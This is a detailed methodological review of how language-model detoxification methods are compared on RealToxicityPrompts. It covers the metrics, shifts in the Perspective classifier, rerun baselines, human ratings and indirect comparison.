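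The classifier may not score all of a very long continuation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. A 20-token continuation has fewer than 100 characters, so it fits. But *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) tests GPT-2 Large and CTRL with continuations of up to 200 tokens on the 5,000 most toxic RTP prompts. At four or more characters per token, which is typical of English, at least a third of a 200-token continuation would go unscored.

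### EMT, toxic share and mean toxicity

Newer papers often replace EMT with the average score from Detoxify, the open-source classifier. This changes both the metric and the classifier, so the scores aren't comparable with older ones, though they look similar because both run from 0 to 1. The table lists four scores for untreated GPT-2 models on the challenging subset.

| Paper | Base model | Measure | Score |
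|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Rudzicz | GPT-2 Small | share of toxic continuations | 0.389 |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | mean Detoxify score | 0.543 |
| Schick and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | share of toxic continuations, beam search | 0.611 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | EMT, 25 continuations | 0.912 |

The models come in four sizes, but size had little effect on untreated models in earlier tests, so most of this spread probably comes from the measures and decoding settings. A detoxified model with an EMT of 0.6 would be a large improvement on the last row but would look worse than untreated GPT-2 Medium in the second row.

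The choice between a mean and a maximum can also change which method wins. Suppose one method produces 24 continuations that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.9, while another produces 25 that all score 0.3. The first has a mean of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.9, and the second has 0.3 for both. The first method therefore wins on the mean but loses on EMT. A developer who wants to prevent rare but severe outputs needs the maximum, while the mean is closer to what someone experiences when reading a single output per prompt.

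Sometimes papers differ only in the classifier. *Whispering Experts* keeps the standard TP over 25 continuations but scores them with its own classifier, because Jigsaw could change Perspective without notice. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the paper's TP and the TP from Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to different definitions of toxic text.

### When Jigsaw retrains the classifier

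Pozzobon and colleagues measured how much unannounced changes to Perspective matter in practice. In early 2023, they used it to rescore texts that other researchers had saved. The texts were identical, so any change in the scores came from the classifier.

Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored RTP itself, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of non-toxic prompts rose from 77,272 to 87,475. Pozzobon and colleagues report the drop in toxic prompts as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts give a drop of 46%. The full sentences shifted even more. Each of the four score bands had started with 25,000 sentences, but after rescoring the lowest band contained 48,600 and the highest only 5,228.

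Many of the changes look like corrections. The older classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest increases were for prompts with unusual or compound swear words that the older classifier had missed.

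As a result, "non-toxic prompts" can refer to different sets in different papers. About 10,300 prompts moved from the toxic class to the non-toxic class, where they now make up 12% of the prompts. A team that used the 2023 scores to draw 10,000 non-toxic prompts would include about 1,200 that the published dataset labels toxic.

Researchers who use RTP usually keep the dataset's prompt labels and score only their new continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues tested the effect of this practice on the original continuations from the 2020 study. They started with the published scores for both prompts and continuations, then rescored only the continuations, as researchers usually do, and finally rescored both. EMT and TP fell when they rescored only the continuations, then rose when they rescored the prompts as well, especially for toxic prompts.

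HELM's results for GPT-3 show how the second change happens even though relabelling a prompt does not alter the text that follows it. The counts below show how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation by the new scores. They are reconstructed from the rates that Pozzobon and colleagues published, which fit a split of 223 toxic and 777 non-toxic prompts under the old labels.

| Prompt labels | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts |
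|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 67 of 223 (30.0%) | 73 of 777 (9.4%) | 140 of 1,000 |
| New | 42 of 116 (36.2%) | 98 of 884 (11.1%) | 140 of 1,000 |

The total is 140 in both rows. A net 107 prompts moved from the toxic class to the non-toxic class, and 25 of them (23%) led to toxic text. That rate is lower than for the prompts that stayed toxic and higher than for those that were already non-toxic, so moving this group raises the average of both classes. The mixed scenario leaves these milder prompts in the toxic class, which makes the model look less toxic in each class than it would under consistent labels.

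Pozzobon and colleagues call the mixed scenario incorrect. They are right if the goal is to report how a model behaves on prompts that the current classifier labels toxic. But a researcher who only wants to rank methods can use the old labels to split the prompts into two fixed lists. The comparison is fair as long as every method gets the same list and the same version of the classifier scores all the continuations. The serious problem arises when different versions score the continuations in one table.

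### UDDIA and its inherited baselines

UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model during generation to reduce both toxicity and social bias, shows the risk of reusing published baseline scores. The UDDIA paper took both its 10,000 non-toxic test prompts and its baseline scores from Liu and colleagues. It reported an EMT of 33.2% for the version with the lowest toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text only months after the paper was accepted at a conference, the EMT was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference.

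If UDDIA's output had been scored a few months later and compared with copied baseline scores, UDDIA would have appeared to beat the large version of DExperts clearly, with 23.6% against 31.4%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the baselines too, DExperts still had the lowest EMT, so UDDIA's entire advantage would have come from the newer classifier.

Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not fix this, because the methods shifted by different amounts. To compare the shifts, Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled each set of scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. GeDi's rescaled EMT stayed at about 0.23, UDDIA's rose from about 0.08 to 0.19, and DAPT's fell from 0.54 to about 0.39. The order of the methods didn't change on EMT, but UDDIA lost most of its lead over GeDi. DExperts and plain GPT-2 had the lowest and highest scores both times, so they would show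 no change on this scale even if their raw scores had moved a long way. Pozzobon and colleagues nevertheless treat the lack of change as a sign of stability.

### Rank changes in HELM

HELM uses the same prompts for every model, but its organisers add models over time and keep the scores of earlier ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models with Perspective in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old, and 24 models changed rank on the toxic fraction for toxic prompts. Recently added models kept their scores, while some older ones, mostly from OpenAI, received lower toxicity scores than before. The published ranking had put them at a disadvantage because their original scores came from an earlier version of Perspective.

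Although 24 models changed rank, only 13 had a different score after rescoring, so at least 11 changed rank just because others moved past them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, climbing from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. With 223 toxic prompts and five continuations each, that drop is about 19 continuations out of 1,115. In a test of this size, the standard error of a toxic fraction near 0.1 is at least 0.009, and about 0.02 if the five continuations for each prompt are identical. HELM's test was therefore too small to separate many of the models in the middle of the ranking, even with a stable classifier.

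### High scores after strong detoxification

A classifier's flags can become less reliable as models become less toxic, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, about 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If a detoxification method reduces the toxic share of the output to 0.2%, only 15% of the flagged texts are toxic.

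Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to rate their models' output. They took 300 continuations from each of eight model versions, oversampling those with high Perspective scores, and had at least three annotators rate each continuation. After correction for the oversampling, average human ratings and Perspective scores largely agreed on which versions were less toxic. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest detoxification, most of these continuations were false positives. The evidence is thin for the most heavily treated version, which combined three methods and had only three samples in the top score band.

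This is a particular problem for EMT and TP. Both depend on the highest-scoring continuation of each prompt, where the classifier's scores and the annotators' ratings differ most. Welbl and colleagues' best combinations have TPs of 0.01 to 0.03 on non-toxic prompts. At that level, a method can improve its score by avoiding harmless text that the classifier rates as toxic, without producing less abuse.

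They found that the classifier often reacted to the names of social groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the standard model and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

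Dialect had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in the English typical of white Americans. The standard model's TP was 0.72 after the first kind of tweet and 0.59 after the second. With the strictest training filter, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw no such gap, giving the standard model average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10 and the filtered model 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of up to 0.04. These ratings cover only 100 samples per group, so they can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the large one in the TP scores.

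Despite these errors, the methods worked. People rated the treated models as less toxic overall, and the training filter helped even though Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the training text and to grade the result. A large drop in Perspective scores is therefore reasonable evidence of a real improvement. A small difference between two methods that both score close to zero is much weaker evidence that one is better.

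### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026 and will not help users move to another service. It handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026, so a research group that had not arranged access by then can no longer get it. At the standard free quota of one request per second, a group starting on December 5 could score about 2.2 million texts before the service closes, enough for roughly nine methods with 250,000 continuations each.

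Until Perspective shuts down, anyone with access to it and saved continuations can repeat what Pozzobon and colleagues did and score an old baseline and a new method with the same version of the classifier. After that, nobody will be able to do this unless Jigsaw releases the model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish the versions for each language and the annotation guidelines.

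The closure also affects research outside detoxification. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 use Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 use it to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 use it to filter training data.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to retrieve from the original datasets. Researchers can use these fixed scores to check how another classifier differs from Perspective on the same texts. But the archive has no scores for new model outputs, so any method developed after 2026 will need a different classifier, and its scores won't be directly comparable with those in older tables.

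## How have researchers tried to make comparisons fair?

Researchers have tried to keep more of the test constant when comparing detoxification methods. Some split the prompts by toxicity or reuse an earlier test set, and others rerun every rival method on one base model. Rerunning keeps the most constant, but it lets researchers choose the settings for methods that compete with their own.

### Separate scores for toxic and non-toxic prompts

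The simplest control is to report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, so that a difference in the mix of prompts isn't mistaken for a difference between methods. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on GPT-2 Large, using 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic RTP prompts. DAPT has a lower EMT than GeDi on the non-toxic prompts (0.331 against 0.387) but a much higher one on the toxic prompts (0.558 against 0.430). On a mixed set, DAPT would have the lower, and therefore better, average EMT if fewer than about 30% of the prompts were toxic, and GeDi would otherwise.

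The split controls difficulty only roughly. The toxic class covers every score from 0.5 to 1, so two samples from it can differ in difficulty, and the labels depend on the classifier. Three papers report an EMT for untreated GPT-2 Large on "non-toxic" prompts, all with 25 continuations, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a limit of 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues report 0.527. Leong and colleagues, who scored the text with their own classifier, report 0.457. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.401, using a newer version of Perspective to label the prompts and score the continuations.

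### A fixed test set

Lu and colleagues, and later Cao and colleagues, tested on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as Liu and colleagues. Using the same prompts rules out random variation between samples and differences in the mix of prompts. However, the copied rows and the new ones still rely on classifiers from different dates. HELM also gave every model the same prompts, but its ranking changed after rescoring.

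Methods tested on the same prompts may also have been trained differently. Quark and PPO were trained on 85,000 other RealToxicityPrompts prompts, with Perspective's score as the reward, while DExperts was trained on human-labelled comments. Some of Quark's lead could therefore come from training on similar prompts with the same classifier that scored the test.

A fixed test set makes a ranking easier to repeat, but the ranking may hold only for that kind of prompt. Lu and colleagues partly checked this by also testing on story openings from WritingPrompts. Quark still had the lowest expected maximum toxicity, but its lead over GeDi shrank from 0.167 on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.068 on the story openings. DExperts was less toxic than GeDi on RealToxicityPrompts (0.314 against 0.363) but more toxic on the story openings (0.343 against 0.261).

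### Rerunning the baselines: DeStein

The strongest control in common use is to rerun all the methods on one base model, with the same prompts and classifier version. Li and colleagues did this for DeStein, which adds a fixed vector to the output of each attention head (a unit that combines information from earlier tokens).

To find the vectors, they had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 most toxic, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely. For each head, the vector z is the average difference between its activations on the polite and the toxic texts, over 20 such pairs. During generation, the head's output h becomes

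h′ = h + s·a·z

where s is the strength of the method (0.38 on GPT-2 Large) and a is the accuracy with which a simple classifier can separate toxic from non-toxic text using that head alone.

To compare detoxification methods, Li and colleagues rescored all of RTP with a current version of Perspective, then sampled 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts using the new labels. Their appendix lists 87,757 prompts as toxic and 11,685 as non-toxic. These counts must be swapped, since the 2023 rescoring found about 11,700 toxic prompts. They tested every method with GPT-2 Large, 25 continuations and nucleus sampling at 0.9.

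| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 0.567 | 27.3 |
| GeDi | 0.416 | 0.314 | 67.6 |
| DAPT | 0.378 | 0.261 | 46.9 |
| Self-Detoxify | 0.360 | 0.235 | 40.7 |
| Goodtriever | 0.314 | 0.171 | 44.9 |
| DisCup | 0.300 | 0.208 | 51.9 |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 0.089 | 74.4 |
| DeStein | 0.203 | 0.061 | 37.8 |

Leong and colleagues' Self-Detoxify runs the prompt once after a toxic prefix and once after a polite one, then steers the attention heads away from the difference. Goodtriever looks up similar labelled comments during generation, and DisCup trains a control prompt using a classifier.

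The team almost certainly produced the scores in all eight rows itself, because it used a new sample of prompts that no earlier table covered. But the paper doesn't say for each row whether the team trained the model or downloaded it. The table lists GPT-2 Large as the base model for every row, while the appendix describes GeDi with GPT-2 XL, which its developers had used. If the GeDi row follows the appendix, its base model differs from that of the other rows.

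A rerun can also contain clerical errors. The appendix lists DAPT with an EMT of 0.419 and a TP of 0.600 on toxic prompts, but averaging these with its non-toxic scores doesn't produce the figures in the main table. An EMT of 0.470 and a TP of about 0.419 would produce them, so someone probably put the TP in the EMT column. The perplexities of GeDi and DisCup also differ between the two tables.

Li and colleagues then tested DeStein on larger models. LMA, short for language model arithmetic, combines the outputs of several models by a formula. These are the EMTs:

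| Base model | None | Self-Detoxify | LMA | DeStein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.622 | 0.559 | 0.501 | 0.437 |
| MPT 7B | 0.506 | 0.386 | 0.408 | 0.291 |

DeStein comes first on all three models, so its lead isn't limited to GPT-2. However, the three rivals that came closest on GPT-2 Large (DExperts, DisCup and Goodtriever) are missing from this test. LMA also used a different decoding strategy, so the researchers left out its perplexity, but they kept its toxicity scores, which decoding affects too. An earlier comparison of five model sizes by Wang and colleagues held the pretraining text constant, which this test did not.

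### Do reruns agree with each other?

Liu and colleagues (2021), Leong and colleagues (2023) and Li and colleagues (2024) each ran DAPT, GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 Large with non-toxic prompts. The table gives EMT, with the reduction from each team's untreated model in brackets.

| Method | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.457 | 0.401 |
| GeDi | 0.363 (31%) | 0.387 (15%) | 0.348 (13%) |
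| DAPT | 0.428 (19%) | 0.331 (28%) | 0.286 (29%) |
| Self-Detoxify | – | 0.329 (28%) | 0.260 (35%) |
| DExperts | 0.314 (40%) | 0.292 (36%) | 0.201 (50%) |

DExperts has the lowest score each time. GeDi scores lower than DAPT in 2021 but higher in both later tests. The DAPT model can't be the cause of the 2023 reversal, because Leong and colleagues used the one that Liu and colleagues had trained. Both teams also took GeDi's trained model from its developers. A different classifier may explain part of the reversal, since the gap between DAPT and GeDi narrowed but didn't close when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 2021 outputs. GeDi's generation settings are a plausible cause of the rest.

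The two later tests also rank these four methods differently on toxic prompts. GeDi has the lowest EMT in 2023 and the highest in 2024, if the corrected DAPT score is right.

The perplexity of DExperts varies even more than its toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, DExperts raises perplexity by 27% in the 2021 test, 11% in the 2023 test and 169% in the 2024 test. The sampling procedure may be responsible. Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's most likely tokens before adding the experts' correction, which excludes unlikely tokens. A program that adds the correction before restricting the choice could let some of them through, even with the same setting of 0.9. The variation in DExperts' results affects the claim that DeStein is more fluent. In the 2024 test, DeStein raises perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 39%, which is far less than DExperts does in that test but more than DExperts does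 in its own developers' test.

### Human judgement on shared prompts

Human ratings don't depend on a classifier, and when raters compare two methods on the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty cancels out. Liu and colleagues used 120 non-toxic prompts to compare DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. For each prompt and rival method, three crowd workers judged each of two pairs of continuations, for a total of 960 pairs. They chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the four rivals, and 10% more often than GPT-2.

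That gap isn't directly comparable to the larger-looking automatic one, in which TP falls from 0.520 to 0.128, because TP depends on the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt and the raters saw one at a time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, those TPs would mean that 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations and 0.5% of DExperts' are toxic, so most pairs would contain nothing toxic for a rater to notice. The human test therefore supports the direction of the automatic result but can't confirm its size.

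Lu and colleagues compared Quark with six rivals in the same way. Quark's own TP is 0.035.

| Rival | Rival's TP | Quark less toxic | Rival less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

Among the rivals other than DAPT, Quark's lead with human raters is larger when the rival is more toxic by Perspective's score. But with two pairs of continuations for each of 100 prompts, there are only 200 comparisons per rival, and a gap of this kind has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Quark could have a real lead over DAPT despite the tie, and the difference between GeDi and DExperts could be chance. The test is large enough to show that Quark improves on GPT-2, but too small to rank all the rivals.

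Human raters have also disagreed with a classifier. In Leong and colleagues' tests, DExperts had lower automatic toxicity than their own method on both kinds of prompt, but the three raters more often chose Leong and colleagues' method as the less toxic. They suggest that the extra models in DExperts learn the same surface patterns as the classifier, so the classifier misses some of DExperts' toxic output. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their reported percentages are consistent with 22 judgements favouring their method, 11 favouring DExperts and 84 ties, and agreement between the raters was only fair.

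Li and colleagues used language models as judges instead. GPT-4 preferred DeStein to DExperts in 79% of comparisons on 100 prompts, and Google's Gemini preferred it in 63%, with 16% ties. They asked the judges a single question about toxicity and relevance together, so a win doesn't show which of the two decided it. Their template also puts DeStein's text first. Language models can favour an answer because of its position, and Li and colleagues don't mention swapping the order.

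### Baselines in three papers from 2026

Singh and colleagues downloaded the models that the ProFS developers had released, and ran EigenShift with its official code and original settings. They write that this makes their baselines "directly comparable to prior literature".

Released models and code let researchers test the rival method itself, with the tuning its developers chose, rather than a reimplementation that might be faulty. The team also used the same prompts, decoding settings and classifier for every row, so the rows are comparable with each other.

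Scores from comparisons designed to be fair are not comparable with those in other papers, because a score still depends on the rest of the test. For instance, ProFS on GPT-J-6B scores lower in Duan and colleagues' test, which used shorter continuations.

A method's original settings may also work badly on a new base model. EigenShift had no visible effect on GPT-2 Medium. It may not work on that model, or it may need different settings. Singh and colleagues adjusted the strength of their own method for each base model, so the comparison favored their method over EigenShift.

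They also added their method on top of each rival, keeping the rival's tuning the same with and without the addition. On Mistral-7B, the addition lowered toxicity from 34.8% to 29.7% for ProFS and from 34.6% to 28.3% for EigenShift, with little change in perplexity. This is good evidence that the new method removes some toxicity that the others miss. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested the rivals at higher strengths.

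Saglam and Kalogerias reran all their baselines and rescored the output because Perspective's toxicity scoring changes over time. Their main test on GPT-2 Large used the challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely to be chosen.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
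| None | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| SASA, highest strength | 0.579 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| RAD, lowest strength | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |
| RAD, highest strength | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 |

DExperts came second on GPT-2 Large in the DeStein paper but is close to useless here, even though both teams reran it on the same base model with a recent version of Perspective. The low temperature is a likely reason. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, a temperature of 0.1 makes the first about 1,000 times as likely as the second. If the program then keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, as the original DExperts does, often just one token is left and the experts can't change the output.

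Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for SASA, which has almost no effect in this test but halved EMT in their own test at a temperature of 1.0. Using the same decoding settings for every method removes one source of confusion, but those settings can still suit some methods much better than others.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on four base models. In their method, HSPD, a language model rewrites a collection of hateful statements in harmless words, and the base model then trains on the result. They compared HSPD with DExperts, LM-Steer (which works through a model's word embeddings) and UniDetox (which trains a model on specially generated text). They tested every method on the same ToxiGen prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, and averaged the scores over five runs. The table gives TP for the kinds of hate that HSPD's training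 text covers.

| Base model | None | LM-Steer | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Using four base models was worthwhile, because LM-Steer beats DExperts on GPT-2 XL but clearly loses to it on OPT and Falcon. HSPD has the best score in every row here, although UniDetox scores slightly better on OPT for a kind of hate outside the training text. According to the abstract, HSPD reduces TP "from 0.42 to 0.18" on GPT-2 XL. But 0.42 is the score of the two best rival methods, and the untreated model scores 0.54.

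The test may favour HSPD because the HSPD pipeline uses Detoxify to choose among several rewrites of each text, and Detoxify also scores the final models. This advantage may be small, since in a simplified version of the pipeline, TP was slightly higher with the selection step (0.28) than without it (0.26).

Reduced variety is probably the larger issue. On GPT-2 XL, HSPD lowers the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.43 to 0.22. If the 25 continuations of a prompt resemble each other, the most toxic one is likely to be closer to the average, so TP can fall even if the average continuation is no less toxic.

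### Unequal tuning

The main objection to rerunning baselines is that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Saglam and Kalogerias tried 126 combinations of settings for TIDE on GPT-2, then ran a new search for each of the other base models. They kept the rivals' default settings, except that they ran RAD and SASA at several strengths. The GPT-2 search also used about 100 RTP prompts on which the model was extremely toxic. Many of these prompts were probably also in the test set, which was the challenging subset of RTP.

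Unequal effort doesn't always make a rival method look more toxic. Li and colleagues tuned Self-Detoxify and set the two exponents that control its strength to 2 and 2.5. Its developers, who wanted to balance toxicity and fluency, had used 0.4 and 0.6. With the higher values, the method lowered EMT on toxic prompts by 35%, compared with 20% in the developers' own test. But it also raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 57%, compared with 16% in the developers' test.

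With only a small adjustment to these values, the method gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity nearly five times that of the untreated model. Li and colleagues conclude that the method adapts poorly to large models. It may also have needed a proper search for settings on Llama 2 7B.

One way to make a comparison fairer is to run the baseline with its developers' released model and recommended settings, as Liu and colleagues did for GeDi. Researchers proposing a rival method then don't choose the baseline's settings, but the recommended settings may not suit the new test, as DExperts' results at low temperature suggest.

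Running each rival method at several strengths is fairer because readers can then compare methods at similar fluency. At its lowest strength, RAD has almost the same perplexity as TIDE and an average maximum toxicity of 0.209, compared with 0.156 for TIDE. At its highest strength, RAD scores 0.134 and appears to beat TIDE, but with clearly higher perplexity. A paper that ran RAD at only one strength could have reported it as either better or worse than TIDE. DeStein has the lowest toxicity and the highest perplexity in that table, but it appears at only one strength, so readers can't tell how it would compare with TIDE at equal fluency.

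A test in the DeStein paper shows that the method's results depend heavily on its strength setting. On 100 prompts, half of them toxic, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6 lowered EMT from 0.426 to 0.270 to 0.107, but raised perplexity from 27.0 to 32.1 to 66.4. At 0.1, DeStein would rank behind every rival in the main table, and at 0.3 it would tie with DExperts. Lower toxicity at a single strength is therefore weak evidence that a method is better than a rival, unless its perplexity is at least as good or the gap in toxicity is larger than the rival could plausibly close with better settings.

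## Can published scores be corrected afterwards?

A reader who can't rerun the methods in two old tables may still be able to correct their scores. The simplest way is to compare how much each method improves on its own untreated base model, rather than comparing the raw scores. This only works if a method's improvement stays the same when the test changes.

### Improvement over the untreated model

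Gehman and colleagues ran the same DAPT model on toxic prompts, on non-toxic prompts and without a prompt, so their results can be used to check whether a correction works. Suppose three papers had each reported one of these results as a different method. A sound correction would give all three the same score, because the model is the same.

DAPT lowers GPT-2's TP from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts, from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.33 to 0.09 without a prompt. Each improvement can be expressed as an absolute drop, a relative drop or an odds ratio. The absolute drop is the difference between the two TPs, and the relative drop divides that difference by the untreated model's TP. The odds ratio divides the treated model's odds, p/(1 − p), by the untreated model's, so a lower ratio means a stronger effect. On toxic prompts the odds fall from 0.88/0.12 = 7.33 to 0.59/0.41 = 1.44,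 which gives an odds ratio of 0.20.

| Measure of DAPT's effect | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt | Predicted TP on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Relative drop | 33% | 52% | 73% | 0.42 |
| Odds ratio | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Drop in risk per continuation | 57% | 60% | 76% | 0.57 |

None of these measures is constant, and the choice of measure changes where DAPT appears to work better. It works better on toxic prompts by the absolute drop and the odds ratio, but better on non-toxic prompts by the relative drop. The relative comparison reverses if the reader counts prompts with no toxic continuation, because DAPT multiplies their share by 3.4 on toxic prompts and by only 1.5 on non-toxic ones.

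The last column applies the effect from non-toxic prompts to GPT-2's TP of 0.88 on toxic prompts. The predictions range from 0.42 to 0.70, and the measured TP is 0.59.

The bottom row comes closest. It converts each TP into a risk per continuation, assuming that all prompts in a class carry the same risk. The conversion also works well for vocabulary shifting, a method from the same study that makes words associated with toxicity less likely. Its risk per continuation falls by 23% on toxic prompts and 24% on non-toxic ones. The figures for the word filter are 21% and 14%, so the conversion isn't reliable for every method.

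It also fails between papers. DAPT lowers the risk per continuation on non-toxic prompts by 39% in the test by Liu and colleagues, compared with 60% in the 2020 test. The odds ratios are 0.52 and 0.32, respectively.

### Indirect comparison

Medical researchers face a similar problem when no trial has compared two treatments directly. *Introduction to network meta-analysis* gives the example of premature infants, where some trials compare lactoferrin (a milk protein) with placebo and others compare probiotics with placebo. Reviewers can estimate the difference between the two treatments through the placebo groups:

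effect of A against B = effect of A against C − effect of B against C

This is called an indirect comparison. For detoxification, C is the untreated base model. In *Distilling Information from a Flood*, Henderson and Brunskill (2018) suggested more generally that machine learning researchers adopt meta-analysis from medicine.

The calculation assumes transitivity, which means that the two sets of trials don't differ in any effect modifier, anything that changes the size of a treatment's effect. If the infants in one set are sicker and this adds the same number of deaths to both groups, the subtraction cancels the difference. But if lactoferrin works better in sicker infants, the estimate is biased. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis* warns that reviewers can never rule out an unknown imbalance in effect modifiers, even when they have balanced all the known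 ones.

Detoxification papers differ in many conditions known to change how well a method works. ProFS is far more effective on GPT-2 Medium than on GPT-J-6B. DExperts works well at an ordinary sampling temperature but hardly at all at a very low one. Subtracting the untreated model's score does not correct for either kind of difference.

The common reference also has to be the same in both studies, according to *The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models*. A placebo is much the same in every trial, but the "untreated model" may be GPT-2 Small in one paper and Llama 2 in another. It can even vary within one table. In the 2020 results for unprompted text, the listed baseline is GPT-2 Small, with a TP of 0.33, but PPLM's base model is GPT-2 Medium, with a TP of 0.45. PPLM's absolute drop is therefore 0.28 from the listed baseline and 0.40 from its own base model.

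*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains that reviewers usually check transitivity by plotting how effect modifiers are distributed across trials, which works only with many trials of each kind. Most pairs of detoxification methods have only one or two papers to compare.

PPLM and GeDi show how badly the method can fail. Using the 2020 scores for PPLM and the 2021 scores for GeDi, the effects on non-toxic prompts are as follows:

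| Method | Absolute drop in TP | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM (2020) | 0.31 | 65% | 0.22 |
| GeDi (2021) | 0.30 | 58% | 0.26 |

After correction, PPLM scores better than GeDi on all three measures, although GeDi clearly won the direct test in 2021. The correction therefore does not fix the false ranking from the raw scores.

An indirect comparison can still get the order right when the gap is large. The relative drop was 52% for DAPT in 2020 and 75% for the large version of DExperts in 2021. DExperts also did better in the direct test in 2021, but by about twice that margin.

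### Reweighting by prompt toxicity

A difference in the mix of prompts is easier to correct. If a paper reports separate scores for toxic and non-toxic prompts, a reader can take a weighted average of them to match the mix in another paper's test.

For example, Wang and colleagues tested their smallest model on all RTP prompts, of which 22% are toxic. Its TP was 57% untreated and 37% with DAPT. Gehman and colleagues report only separate scores for the two classes, but these can be combined in the same proportions:

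GPT-2: 0.22 × 0.88 + 0.78 × 0.48 = 0.57

GPT-2 with DAPT: 0.22 × 0.59 + 0.78 × 0.23 = 0.31

The untreated models' scores now match, but the DAPT scores differ by six percentage points. The mix of prompts can't explain this gap, so something else must, such as the base model or the training text.

The reader should reweight the scores before calculating the effect, because averaging the effects can give a wrong answer, especially for odds ratios. DAPT's odds ratio is 0.20 on toxic prompts and 0.32 on non-toxic ones, but 0.34 on the mixture, which is higher than in either class. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility: the odds ratio can change with the mix of prompts even if it is the same in every class.

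Reweighting needs a score for each class of prompt, and Liu and colleagues tested only non-toxic prompts. Without further assumptions, the missing TP on toxic prompts could be anything from 0 to 1. On a set with 22% toxic prompts, DAPT's TP would be between 0.28 and 0.50, and DExperts' would be between 0.10 and 0.32. These ranges overlap, so the scores don't show which method would have the lower TP.

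Every method in the 2020 table has a higher TP on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones. If that also holds in the 2021 test, which is plausible, DAPT's TP on the mixed set is at least 0.36 and DExperts' is at most 0.32. DExperts then has the lower TP as long as less than about 27% of the prompts are toxic. With a higher share, the ranges overlap again.

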